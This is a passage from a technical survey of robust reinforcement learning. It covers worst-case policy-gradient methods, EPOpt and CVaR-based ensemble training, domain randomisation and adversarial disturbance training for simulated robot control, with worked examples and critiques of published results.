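The computation this schedule requires depends on the inner algorithm. Robust value iteration reduces its error by a factor of $\gamma$ per sweep, so each outer step needs only about one more sweep than the last. Wang and colleagues also propose a gradient method that updates the transition probabilities and takes order $\epsilon_t^{-2}$ steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound on the number of gradient steps grows by a factor of about 540 million over 1,000 outer updates. The schedule is probably stricter than necessary, because the convergence bound seems to require only that the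 tolerances add up to order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ updates. Tolerances proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ would satisfy this, and the bound on gradient steps would then grow by a factor of only 1,000 over the same updates.

For larger problems, the adversary has its own parameters, which it uses to multiply each nominal probability by $\exp(\eta^\top\phi(s')/\lambda_{sa})$ before rescaling the results to sum to one. The worst case in a KL ball has this form when the value function is linear in the features $\phi$. This parameterization still needs a separate $\lambda_{sa}$ for every state-action pair, and the proof that the inner loop finds the worst model applies only when the adversary uses a full table of probabilities. On an inventory problem, this version had a lower worst-case cost than non-robust policy gradient.

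Wang and colleagues claimed that the outer loop reaches a global optimum in order $\epsilon^{-4}$ updates for any compact uncertainty set, as long as the inner loop is accurate. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) refuted this claim and a similar one in Kitamura's earlier work. Its counterexample has three states, two actions and two possible models. The worst-case cost is 0.505 for always taking the second action and 0.1 for always taking the first. Yet gradient descent stays close to the worse policy, because every small change to that policy raises its worst-case cost. A step that lowers the cost under one model raises it under the other.

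They also prove that finding a good policy for a finite list of models is NP-hard in general. At $\gamma = 0.9$, with costs of at most 1 per step, total discounted cost ranges from 0 to 10, and even finding a policy within 3.6 of the optimum is NP-hard. Controlling a drone whose unknown payload weight comes from a list of possible weights belongs to this class of problems, so training on the worst payload is not generally guaranteed to find the best policy.

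The $\epsilon^{-4}$ guarantee still holds when each policy has a unique worst transition model, which a suitable penalty on the adversary can ensure. It also holds when one worst model gives the highest cost for every action at once, as with state-action rectangular sets, including R-contamination. Whether it holds for state-rectangular sets is still an open question, although Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that it does. Even where the guarantee holds, the bound on the number of updates contains a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{36}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

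### A closed form for the worst model

For p-norm balls, no inner search is necessary. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that under state-action rectangularity, the worst model is

$$P_\theta(\cdot|s,a) = \hat P(\cdot|s,a) - \rho_{sa}\,u .$$

The vector $u$ is the same for every pair. Its entries sum to zero, and for the 2-norm it is the value function minus its mean, scaled to length one. The adversary therefore moves probability from high-value to low-value states in the same pattern everywhere, and only the amount varies. For a fixed policy, the change in the transition matrix is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so it has rank one. State-rectangular balls give the same structure, but the amounts also depend on the policy.

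A standard formula for rank-one changes then gives the worst-case visits without simulating the worst model:

$$d_{\text{worst}} = d - \gamma\,\frac{\sum_s d(s)\rho_s}{1+\gamma\sum_s d_u(s)\rho_s}\;d_u .$$

Here $d$ is the discounted number of nominal visits from the usual start, $d_u$ is the same quantity with $u$ in place of the starting distribution, and $\rho_s$ is the policy's average radius in state $s$. In the two-state example, $u$ is about (0.71, −0.71) and the radius is 0.141. The correction moves 0.9 visits from the good state to the bad one, so the good state's count falls from 8.2 to 7.3 and the bad state's rises from 1.8 to 2.7.

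On random problems with up to 500 states and 50 actions, the robust update for the 1-norm took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one. A version that used linear programming took 77 to 5,343 times as long.

This efficiency depends on having tables. Computing $u$ requires the value of every state, and $u$ has negative entries, so it isn't a real starting distribution. A simulator could start separate trajectories from the positive and negative parts and subtract the results, but the formula also divides one estimated quantity by another, which introduces bias. Kumar and colleagues leave unbiased estimation from samples unresolved and suggest deep networks as future work. The closed form also omits the requirement that probabilities be non-negative, as do the earlier penalties for norm balls.

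*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* finds a rank-one worst model without assuming rectangularity and gives an approximate policy gradient for it. If this model is unique for every policy, the first condition of Kitamura and colleagues would rule out bad local optima. Otherwise, gradient ascent may still get stuck in one.

### Moving the dynamics in the outer loop

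*Accelerated Policy Gradient for s-rectangular Robust MDPs with Large State Spaces* (Chen and Huang, ICML 2024) swaps the two loops. The outer loop moves the dynamics towards the worst case, and the inner loop finds the best policy for the current dynamics.

The swap works because the objective includes a small entropy bonus. Each model then has a unique best policy, so the adversary's objective is smooth, and the order of the minimum and maximum no longer matters. A near-equilibrium of the modified game is near-optimal for the original problem, up to an error proportional to the size of the bonus. Finding one with exact gradients takes order $\epsilon^{-3}\log(1/\epsilon)$ iterations for convex, state-rectangular uncertainty sets. The swap also avoids the open question about descending the worst-case cost directly.

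For large state spaces, Chen and Huang make both the action values and the transition probabilities linear in known features:

$$Q(s,a)\approx\phi(s,a)^\top w, \qquad P_\xi(s'|s,a)=\psi(s,a,s')^\top\xi .$$

The method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-7}\log(1/\epsilon)$ samples. These must come from the current adversarial model $P_\xi$, which gives the correct state weights but requires a simulator that can run any dynamics in the set.

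### Robust natural actor-critic

Zhou and colleagues use only the nominal simulator. Their robust natural actor-critic (RNAC) starts each round by running the current policy for $K$ transitions and fitting a linear critic $V_w$ with robust temporal-difference learning. RNAC gets the worst-case backup from either double sampling or the metric-based penalty.

The actor then collects $N$ more transitions and computes a robust target for each one from the fitted critic. It regresses these targets on the policy's own features $\phi(s,a)$ to get a weight vector $u$, and updates $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta u$. For a policy whose action probabilities are proportional to $e^{\phi(s,a)^\top\theta}$, this amounts to

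$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,e^{\eta\,\phi(s,a)^\top u}.$$

If two equally likely actions have estimated values of 8.5 and 8.2 and $\eta = 1$, the better action's probability rises from 50% to about 57%.

This is a natural gradient step, which measures the size of a change by how much the action probabilities move rather than how much the parameters do. If the features can represent the robust action values exactly, every state gets the right update, regardless of how often the simulator visits it. Otherwise, the regression trades off errors between states, giving more weight to those visited more often under the nominal model. In the two-state example where the policy can't tell the states apart, the simulator spends 80% of its time in the good state in the long run. The fitted advantage of the risky action is $0.8\times1-0.2\times3.5=0.1$, so RNAC would settle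 on the wrong action.

The convergence theorems include this problem in their error terms. With rapidly growing step sizes, the gap to the optimal robust return after $T$ updates is at most

$$\Big(1-\frac{1-\gamma}{M}\Big)^{T-1}\big(V^*-V^0+\log|A|\big) + \Big(\frac{2}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2M}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)(\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}+\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}).$$

Here $V^*$ and $V^0$ are the optimal and initial worst-case returns, and $|A|$ is the number of actions. The constant $M\ge1$ limits how much more often the optimal policy visits any state, under any allowed model, than that state is drawn from the starting distribution. The statistical error $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ falls as $1/\sqrt K + 1/\sqrt N$, so the number of samples needed is of order $\epsilon^{-2}$.

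The approximation error $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ measures how badly the linear features fit the robust values and action values, and includes a factor for the difference between worst-case and nominal visits. More data does not eliminate this error, and at $\gamma=0.99$ the last bracket in the bound multiplies it by at least 20,200. Returns cannot exceed 100 when rewards are at most 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee unless the combined error is below about 0.005.

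The growing steps must also increase quickly. At $\gamma = 0.99$, each must be at least 101 times larger than the previous one, so the algorithm soon chooses the action with the highest estimated value almost every time. Zhou and colleagues prefer constant steps in practice. Their theorem for constant steps requires on the order of $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples and bounds the average gap over all updates, again with an error multiplier of at least 20,200. It also relies on the transition dominance condition described earlier.

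### Which policies the proofs cover

| Method | Uncertainty set | Policies and values | Requirement for error $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination gradient | R-contamination | Tables | $\epsilon^{-3}$ updates, or $\epsilon^{-7}$ samples |
| Double loop | State-action rectangular, after the 2026 correction | Tables | $\epsilon^{-4}$ updates |
| Rank-one gradient | Rectangular p-norm balls | Tables | Exact formula, no sample bound |
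| Swapped loops | Convex, state-rectangular | Linear action values and dynamics | $\epsilon^{-7}\log(1/\epsilon)$ samples |
| RNAC, linear | Double sampling or metric-based, small radius | Linear features | $\epsilon^{-2}$ or $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples, plus approximation error |
| RNAC, general | Double sampling, small radius | Finite class of value functions, smooth policies | $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples, plus approximation error |

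None of these results covers a neural actor and critic as engineers train them. The result in the last row comes closest, because a network stored with finite precision belongs to a finite class of functions. But its proof assumes the critic finds the best fit in the class at every step, which gradient descent on a network does not guarantee.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended the theory in other directions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) proves that estimates of a policy's robust values converge with high probability when states are continuous. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) adds constraints. Its algorithm can take robust action values from RNAC's critic, although its simplified error bound uses as many features as there are states. Kitamura and colleagues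 prove that even deciding whether a policy can satisfy several robust constraints is NP-hard under state-action rectangularity, so no efficient method can work for every such problem unless P = NP.

Some recent algorithms target large problems more directly. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) optimises against uncertainty in models learned from a fixed dataset and limits how far each update moves the policy. It was designed for offline learning and tested on D4RL, a standard collection of offline tasks. These tasks normally score a policy in the simulator that produced the data, so good results mainly show that the method protects against errors in the learned model. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) still describes exact worst-case evaluation as a computationally demanding nested problem that many methods only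 approximate.

### RNAC with neural networks

In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues combined the robust critic with PPO, which limits how far each update can change the action probabilities. The actor and critic networks each had two hidden layers of 64 units and trained for 3 million steps. The actor trained on states from the nominal simulator, although its advantages came from robust targets. The two-state example has the same mismatch, and here no theorem bounds its effect.

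The main tests covered three MuJoCo tasks, with results averaged over 30 seeded runs. Zhou and colleagues raised the leg joint's stiffness from 0 to 50 in Hopper, stiffened the foot joint in Walker2d, and reduced the back actuator's range from 1.0 to about 0.3 in HalfCheetah. Double sampling used two successors and a radius of 1/6, while the metric-based version used a radius of 0.00001 in the deterministic simulator. In all three tasks, both versions lost reward more slowly than ordinary PPO as the changes grew. In the unchanged simulator, double sampling earned slightly less reward than PPO, and the metric-based version earned a similar amount or more.

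The radii make it hard to attribute these gains to the robust objectives. The radius of 1/6 is far above the stability limit given earlier, but the perturbation may have been mild, since the two sampled successors differed only because of tiny action noise and probably had similar values. In the metric-based version, even a weight norm of 100 would lower the values by only about 0.1 in total, and by almost the same amount in every state.

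PPO is also a weak baseline on HalfCheetah. In the unchanged simulator, SAC scored more than 14,000 and the PPO-based methods scored less than 3,000, although SAC took at least five times as long to train. Zhou and colleagues left SAC out of the HalfCheetah plots because its scores were so much higher.

They also trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to drive to a target up to 2 metres away. The robot moved at a constant 15 cm per second, and the policy controlled only its turning, with actions from −2 to 2. They trained the policy in a simulator, with random action noise between −0.5 and 0.5 for double sampling and no noise for the metric-based version. In the test, they added noise between 1.0 and 1.5, which always pushed the steering in the same direction.

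| Method | Reached target, noisy training | Reached target, noise-free training |
|---|---|---|
| RNAC | 100% | 100% |
| Action noise envelope | 67.5% | 13% |
| Dynamics randomisation | 9% | 2% |
| PPO | 0% | 0% |

Both RNAC policies also completed the task on the physical robot under perturbation, where PPO failed. This success is large and useful in practice, but at least part of the test lay outside the uncertainty set. Double sampling can only reweight outcomes that occur in training, and a constant push of 1.0 or more produces turns that training noise of at most 0.5 often cannot.

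## Training on the worst part of an ensemble of simulators

RNAC trains its actor in a single simulator and gets all its pessimism from the critic. An engineer who can run the simulator at many masses and friction levels can take a more direct approach and train the policy on the settings where it does worst. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) introduced an early algorithm of this kind, EPOpt (ensemble policy optimisation).

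### EPOpt step by step

The engineer chooses a probability distribution over the simulator's physical parameters and the fraction $\epsilon$ of episodes to train on. Each iteration goes as follows.

1. Draw $N$ sets of parameters from the distribution.
2. Run the current policy for one episode with each set, keeping the parameters fixed throughout the episode.
3. Find $Q_\epsilon$, the $\epsilon$-quantile of the $N$ returns.
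4. Discard every episode with a return above $Q_\epsilon$.
5. Take one ordinary policy-gradient step on the remaining episodes.

Rajeswaran and colleagues collected 240 episodes per iteration, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$ each update used 24 of them. For the last step they chose TRPO, which limits how far one update can change the action probabilities. The policy never observes the parameters, so a single policy has to work for all their values.

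Starting with a small $\epsilon$ made learning unstable. Training therefore began with a warm-up period at $\epsilon = 1$, which keeps every episode. In the Hopper comparison below, the warm-up lasted for the first 100 of 200 iterations.

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues later explained this instability as "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In one of their mazes, the short path to the target crosses a zone where a guard deducts points in 20% of episodes. The deduction averages 32 points, twice the reward for reaching the target. A longer path avoids the guard, but episodes that reach the target this way never rank among the worst 5%, so the learner discards them.

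The learner can even get stuck completely. If the worst 25% of episodes all have the same return and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, no small change to the policy affects the average of the worst 5%, so the gradient is zero. With 400 episodes per update, the probability of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. The CeSoR algorithm gradually lowers $\epsilon$ from 1 while sampling difficult conditions more often. It therefore trains on successful behaviour under difficult conditions, and learned the longer path where the standard method failed.

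### Why the baseline matters

A policy-gradient step makes actions more likely if their episode beat a reference return, called the baseline, and less likely if it did not. In ordinary training, any constant baseline gives the right average direction. Training on the worst episodes is less forgiving. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, showed that the gradient of the average return over the worst $\epsilon$ share of episodes is

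$$\mathbb E\big[(R-q_\epsilon)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)\;\big|\;R\le q_\epsilon\big],$$

where $R$ is the return of episode $\tau$, $P_\theta(\tau)$ is its probability and $q_\epsilon$ is the $\epsilon$-quantile of returns. The baseline has to be this quantile, because changing the policy also changes which episodes are among the worst.

Suppose a risky action fails in 15% of all episodes, with returns spread evenly from 0 to 30, and every other episode returns more. The worst tenth of episodes then return between 0 and 20, and all of them contain the risky action. With a baseline of 20, each of these episodes makes the action less likely, as it should. With no baseline, their positive returns make it more likely. If the baseline is their average return of 10, the increases and decreases cancel out.

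EPOpt's baseline is close to the last of these, since it is a linear function fitted only to the episodes the algorithm keeps. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that it worked well in practice, and that performance fell very quickly when they trained without a baseline after the warm-up. We would expect this drop from the example, because Hopper's rewards are mostly positive.

### Adapting the ensemble

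The engineer's distribution may be far from the real system. EPOpt can correct it by alternating between training in simulation and running an episode on the target system. After each such episode, it draws candidate parameters $p_i$ and gives each a weight

$$w_i \propto \frac{P(p_i)}{P_S(p_i)}\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\,|\,s_t,a_t,p_i),$$

where $P(p_i)$ is the candidate's probability under the current ensemble and $P_S(p_i)$ its probability under the distribution that supplied the candidates. Parameters that make the observed transitions likely gain weight. The algorithm fits a new distribution to the weighted candidates and trains the policy again.

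In one test, the target was a Hopper whose mass and friction were very unlikely under the initial ensemble. The policy's return passed 2,500 after five target episodes, and the policy performed well after 11. Training a policy from scratch on the target with TRPO would have taken more than 20,000 episodes, although this comparison leaves out EPOpt's simulated episodes. The target was another setting of the same simulator, so some choice of parameters could match it exactly. For a real robot, an exact match may not exist, and the number of candidate settings needed grows quickly with the number of parameters.

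### Results on Hopper

The main Hopper ensemble varied torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. Torso mass, for example, followed a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, cut off at 3 and 9. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained the single-model policy only at the mean parameter values, and tested each policy on a grid of values.

| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile |
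|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1,710 | 352 | 414 |
| $\epsilon = 1$ | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 |
| $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 |
| $\epsilon = 0.4$ | 3,126 | 1,013 | 1,241 |
| $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 |
| $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 |
| $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 |

Varying the simulator accounts for most of the improvement. Training on the whole ensemble instead of one model nearly doubles the mean and more than triples both percentiles, even without selecting bad episodes. Selecting the worst tenth of episodes then doubles the 10th percentile and lowers the mean by only 5%.

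Rajeswaran and colleagues conclude that decreasing $\epsilon$ makes the policy more robust, but their results do not show this at every step. The 5th and 10th percentiles are both lower at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $0.4$ than at $1$. Decreasing $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the 5th percentile by only 44 points and lowers the 10th percentile and the mean. Each update at 0.05 uses 12 episodes, so noisier gradients may be part of the reason. The table does not report the spread across training runs, so some of these differences could be chance.

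In another experiment, every training model had a torso mass of 6, and only the other three parameters varied. The EPOpt policy with $\epsilon = 0.1$ still handled a broad range of masses and did better than the single-model policy, though not as well as when training also varied the mass. This is encouraging for real robots, which differ from the simulator in ways nobody can list in full. But the comparison did not include $\epsilon = 1$, so it is unclear whether training on the worst episodes helped or whether varying the models would have done as well by itself.

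### The worst case that EPOpt states

The stated objective is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level $\epsilon$, which is the average over the worst $\epsilon$ share of outcomes. Here the outcomes are the mean returns $J_p(\pi)$ of policy $\pi$ in the different models $p$. CVaR has an equivalent worst-case form:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\epsilon(\pi) = \min_w\, \mathbb E_p\big[w(p)\,J_p(\pi)\big], \qquad 0\le w(p)\le\tfrac1\epsilon,\quad \mathbb E_p[w(p)]=1.$$

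The adversary can make any model up to $1/\epsilon$ times as likely, and it does best by putting all the weight on the worst $\epsilon$ fraction of the ensemble.

This adversary reweights the models once, before the episode starts, whereas the adversary in a per-step robust MDP can choose new dynamics in every state. In the earlier drone example, reweighting the payloads cannot raise the direct route's penalty, so the objective correctly ranks this route above the detour.

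CVaR also differs from the minimum over all parameters. If 1% of models return 0 and the rest return 100, the minimum is 0, but the CVaR at $\epsilon = 0.1$ is 90 because the adversary can raise the share of bad models to at most 10%.

The result thus depends on how likely each parameter value is, as well as on which values are possible. Torso masses above 8.5 make up about 2.6% of the Hopper ensemble. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the adversary can give them at most 26% of the weight, but it could give them 83% if the distribution were uniform from 3 to 9. An engineer who knows only a range for the mass has to assume a distribution over it, and this choice can matter as much as $\epsilon$.

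### Bad models and unlucky episodes

EPOpt's objective depends on each model's mean return, but the algorithm ranks individual episodes. Suppose 90% of the models return 100 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, while the other 10% always return 50. The first group's mean is 80, so the second group is the worst tenth of models, and the CVaR over models at $\epsilon = 0.1$ is 50. But 18% of all episodes return 0, all from the first group. EPOpt trains on only the worst 10% of episodes, so it would never train on the models that determine its objective.

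Ranking episodes can also favour the wrong policy. Suppose another policy halves the failure probability in the first group to 0.1 but lowers the steady models' return to 40. The CVaR over models falls from 50 to 40, but the CVaR over episodes rises from 0 to 4, because only 9% of episodes now return 0 and the rest of the worst tenth return 40.

CVaR over episodes also has a worst-case form, but its adversary can change the random outcomes within a model as well as the choice of model. The only limit is that no episode can become more than $1/\epsilon$ times as likely. Narayanaswami, Sudarsanam and Ravindran (2019) note in *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* that EPOpt would select the worst fraction of episodes even if the simulator parameters had no effect on the return.

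In Hopper, the gap was probably small by the end of training. Within a given model, the 10th percentile of the EPOpt policy's returns was almost the same as its mean, so the return from one episode was a good indication of how well the policy performed on that model. Early in training, when random actions often make the robot fall, ranking models by one episode is likely to be less reliable.

Averaging several episodes per model before ranking reduces the error. With ten episodes each, a model in the first group of the example averages below 50 only 0.6% of the time, but this takes ten times as much simulation.

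Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) prove in *Train Hard, Fight Easy* that ranking models by their mean return also removes the baseline problem. A policy update can change an episode's probability but not how often each model occurs, so the worst share of models keeps the same total probability and any constant baseline gives the right gradient. In their experiments, however, they ranked each model by a single run of two episodes.

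### Averaging over models

With $\epsilon = 1$, EPOpt is domain randomisation, so the second row of the Hopper table also shows how that method performs. Domain randomisation is a strong baseline even without a worst-case objective, because varied training helps so much by itself. In the tests of Zouitine and colleagues described earlier, it beat M2TD3 on average over fixed parameters, though not on the worst ones.

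Soft-robust learning also optimises an average. In *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018) put a probability distribution on the uncertainty set, separately for each state, and replace the set with its average transition model. They aim for a policy less cautious than a fully robust one. The critic's targets use the expected next value under the average model, and the actor-critic algorithm for this model converges to a local optimum.

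Averaging can remove the robustness altogether. In the recurring example, a uniform distribution over probabilities from 0.7 to 0.9 has an average of 0.8, the nominal value, so the soft-robust policy is the same as the ordinary policy.

The average model can also misstate the average return. Suppose a working machine keeps working at the next step with probability 0.1 or 0.9, each equally likely, and a broken machine recovers with probability 0.5. The two versions of the machine work 36% and 83% of the time, or about 60% on average. In the average model, the probability of continuing to work is 0.5, and the machine works only 50% of the time. Derman and colleagues equate the average model's return with the average return, but the two agree in general only if the machine draws a new probability at every step. Domain randomisation avoids this error because it keeps the parameters fixed for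 a whole episode.

### Risk at every step

A learner can apply a risk measure such as CVaR inside the Bellman backup instead of to whole episodes. In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) use the target

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\rho_{p\sim\mu(s,a)}\Big(\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}\,V(s')\Big),$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ is a distribution over transition models and $\rho$ is the risk measure. They prove that this gives the worst case over reweightings of $\mu(s,a)$, chosen separately for each state-action pair, and that the operator contracts by $\gamma$. Their method, RAMU, therefore has a per-step robust objective, unlike EPOpt.

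*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) points out that the CVaR of a whole return does not split into a CVaR at each step. Suppose each of two steps independently gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. The worst half of the totals averages 5, but taking the worst half at each step gives a total of 0. Per-step CVaR is therefore more pessimistic at the same level, though it is easier to compute with a critic.

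RAMU needs only one simulator. From each observed transition, it creates five alternatives in which every coordinate of the state changes by 80% to 120% of the observed amount. It computes a target for each alternative, sorts the targets and takes a weighted average. With the risk measure used in the main experiments, the lowest target gets about 46% of the weight and the highest gets about 6%.

Unlike a KL or chi-square ball, this set contains alternatives to the simulator's transition even when the simulator is deterministic. But a coordinate that does not change in the observed transition does not change in the alternatives either, so the set excludes a gust of wind that pushes over a robot at rest.

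Queeney and Benosman tested RAMU on five simulated control tasks with a limit on unsafe steps. They trained each method with five random seeds and changed the physics at test time. Rewards and costs in the table are relative to a safe learning method without robustness.

| Method | Share of tests within the safety limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
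| RAMU, risk-averse | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomisation, same parameter as the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

As in Hopper, most of the gain came from training on varied dynamics. Averaging over the alternatives raised the share of safe tests by 23 percentage points, and risk aversion added another 6. Domain randomisation earned the highest reward when it varied the parameter that changed in the test, but it hardly helped when it varied a different one. RAMU's lead over domain randomisation was small, but it is more impressive than it looks because RAMU had no information about which parameter would change.

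*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) uses a stricter worst case than RAMU, guarding against the worst transition model instead of the worst reweighting of models. Its policies were safe in 87% of test environments, compared with 80% for RAMU's, but earned slightly less reward.

### Choosing the difficulty during training

EPOpt finds difficult models by trial and error and discards most of the episodes it simulates. Narayanaswami and colleagues instead learn how the return depends on the simulator's parameters. A bandit algorithm tries parameter settings with low predicted returns and fits a polynomial to the results. The learner then draws many parameter sets, predicts their returns, and runs episodes only for those with the lowest predictions. In Hopper and HalfCheetah tests with varying torso mass, the policies matched or beat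 EPOpt's reported performance in all but one case.

The polynomial also pools episodes with similar parameters, which averages out some of their luck. As long as the polynomial fits well, this makes the ranking closer to a ranking of models.

RoML, the main algorithm in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, refits its sampling distribution after each batch to roughly the worst 20% of tasks, and it trains on every episode it runs. It is for meta-reinforcement learning, in which a policy with memory adapts to each new task. Greenberg and colleagues added it to VariBAD, an existing meta-reinforcement learning method, without changing VariBAD's settings. The table shows the average return on the worst 5% of 1,000 test tasks, over 30 seeds.

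| Robot and varying parameters | VariBAD | VariBAD with RoML |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mass | 1,072 | 1,259 |
| HalfCheetah, mass, head size and damping | 835 | 935 |
| Humanoid, mass | 1,283 | 1,378 |
| Ant, mass | 1,370 | 1,385 |

RoML improved this measure in all 18 comparisons, although some gains were as small as the one for Ant. A version that discarded all but the worst 5% of tasks, much as EPOpt does, scored only 38 on the first task. Greenberg and colleagues suspect that this left too little data in each batch. The published algorithm also has no warm-up, so blindness to success is another possible cause.

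The sampling distribution can also limit RoML. If the distribution has a single peak, the learner cannot focus on very light and very heavy robots at the same time, even if both are difficult.

A curriculum can also vary the radius of an uncertainty set, as Satheesh and colleagues did in their self-paced method of November 2025. The earlier comparison used small changes in physics. The table below shows average returns for Satheesh and colleagues' PPO versions when each parameter is multiplied by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5.

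| Task | PPO | Fixed radius | Linear schedule | Random radius | Self-paced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 386 | 478 | 134 | 448 | 935 |
| Walker2d | 611 | 293 | 512 | 368 | 636 |
| Hopper | 416 | 267 | 413 | 313 | 474 |
| Humanoid | 127 | 128 | 137 | 132 | 215 |

The self-paced version had the highest average on every task, but it beat PPO by well over the error margins only on HalfCheetah. The linear schedule did worse than PPO on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, so starting with an easier problem is not enough to make robust training work. Satheesh and colleagues label the random-radius version "domain randomisation", but it randomises the size of the uncertainty set rather than the simulator's masses or friction, so its low scores don't show how well ordinary domain randomisation works.

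Their convergence bound contains an error that more training does not remove, because the radius settles below its target. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it settles about $49.5\,\bar\eta/\alpha$ below, where $\bar\eta$ is the average dual variable and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the schedule pulls the radius towards the target. With $\bar\eta = 1$, getting within 0.01 of the target requires an $\alpha$ of about 5,000. If $\alpha$ is too small, a schedule that starts at zero stays at zero, and the method trains an ordinary policy.

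## Training against an adversary that disturbs the dynamics

EPOpt finds difficult conditions by sampling simulator settings at random. Adversarial training instead uses a second policy, the adversary, that learns to create them. The adversary disturbs the simulation at every step while the first policy trains, and its reward is the negative of the first policy's reward.

### When the game is a robust MDP

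Let $\mu$ be the policy, $\nu$ the adversary and $b$ its disturbance. The two play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

$$\max_\mu\min_\nu\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Big].$$

For a fixed adversary, the disturbances are just part of the environment, so the policy faces ordinary dynamics

$$P_\nu(s'|s,a)=\sum_b \nu(b|s)\,P(s'|s,a,b).$$

The game is therefore a robust MDP whose uncertainty set contains one transition model for each possible adversary, although the disturbances may also change the rewards. If the adversary sees only the state, the same disturbance applies whatever action the policy takes, and the set is state-rectangular. If it also sees the action, the set is state-action rectangular. If it must choose one friction value for a whole episode, the set is parametric and non-rectangular. The next section covers adversaries that alter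 only the policy's observations and leave the dynamics unchanged.

The equivalence requires the adversary to find the true minimum. A half-trained adversary leaves the return above the worst case, so the policy looks more robust than it is. When their expectations are exact, the dual formulas described earlier can underestimate the worst-case return but not overestimate it.

### Disturbance forces

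Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL; Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trains the policy and adversary networks in turns. It freezes the adversary and updates the policy several times with TRPO, then freezes the policy and updates the adversary. The adversary applies forces at points the engineer chooses, such as the foot in Hopper, or the torso and both feet in HalfCheetah. This lets the engineer target known weak points and give the adversary abilities that the robot lacks.

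Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds, for 500 iterations on most tasks. In tests without any disturbance, RARL's average reward was higher than that of ordinary TRPO in HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d. The best policies differed less, so part of RARL's benefit was that fewer training runs went badly. RARL's best policy scored 5,444 in HalfCheetah against TRPO's 5,093, and 5,854 against 5,418 in Walker2d, but it scored slightly lower in Swimmer and Hopper.

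RARL policies also lost less reward when the torso mass or friction changed. The robust objective does not fully explain this result, because extra torso mass acts like an extra force on the torso, and Hopper's adversary can push only the foot. Pinto and colleagues describe their objective as a CVaR in which the force limit corresponds to the percentile. This is only an analogy, because CVaR is defined over a probability distribution of conditions and RARL has none.

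### Disturbing the action

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) let the adversary interfere with the robot's actions. The engineer then has to choose only one number, $\alpha$, which sets the adversary's strength.

In their probabilistic model, the adversary's action replaces the policy's with probability $\alpha$, like an occasional sudden push. The optimal value satisfies

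$$V(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_b Q(s,b),$$

where $Q$ is the robust action value. This resembles R-contamination, except that the adversary can cause only outcomes that one of the robot's own actions could cause. Suppose that beside a ditch the best action is worth 10 and the worst is worth 0, while a metre further away they are worth 9.5 and 9. At $\alpha=0.1$ the two positions are worth 9 and 9.45, so the robot keeps its distance. Uniform R-contamination would lower both positions' values by the same rule and leave the robot beside the ditch.

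Tessler and colleagues prove that this model is a robust MDP with a convex, rectangular uncertainty set and a deterministic optimal policy. Their algorithm finds the best policy against the current adversary, then moves the adversary a fraction $\eta$ of the way to its best one-step response. Each round multiplies the error bound by $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=0.1$, this factor is 0.999, so the bound shrinks about ten times more slowly than with full updates ($\eta=1$).

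In the noisy model, the robot executes $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b$, where $a$ is the policy's action and $b$ is the adversary's. This is closer to the constant drag of a heavier body, but the optimal policy may have to be random. Suppose actions lie between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the reward is the distance of the executed action from zero. The adversary can cancel any predictable action, leaving a reward of 0, but a policy that flips a coin between −1 and 1 earns 0.5 on average whatever the adversary does. The neural version trains deterministic policies for both models, so it can miss the noisy model's optimum even with perfect training.

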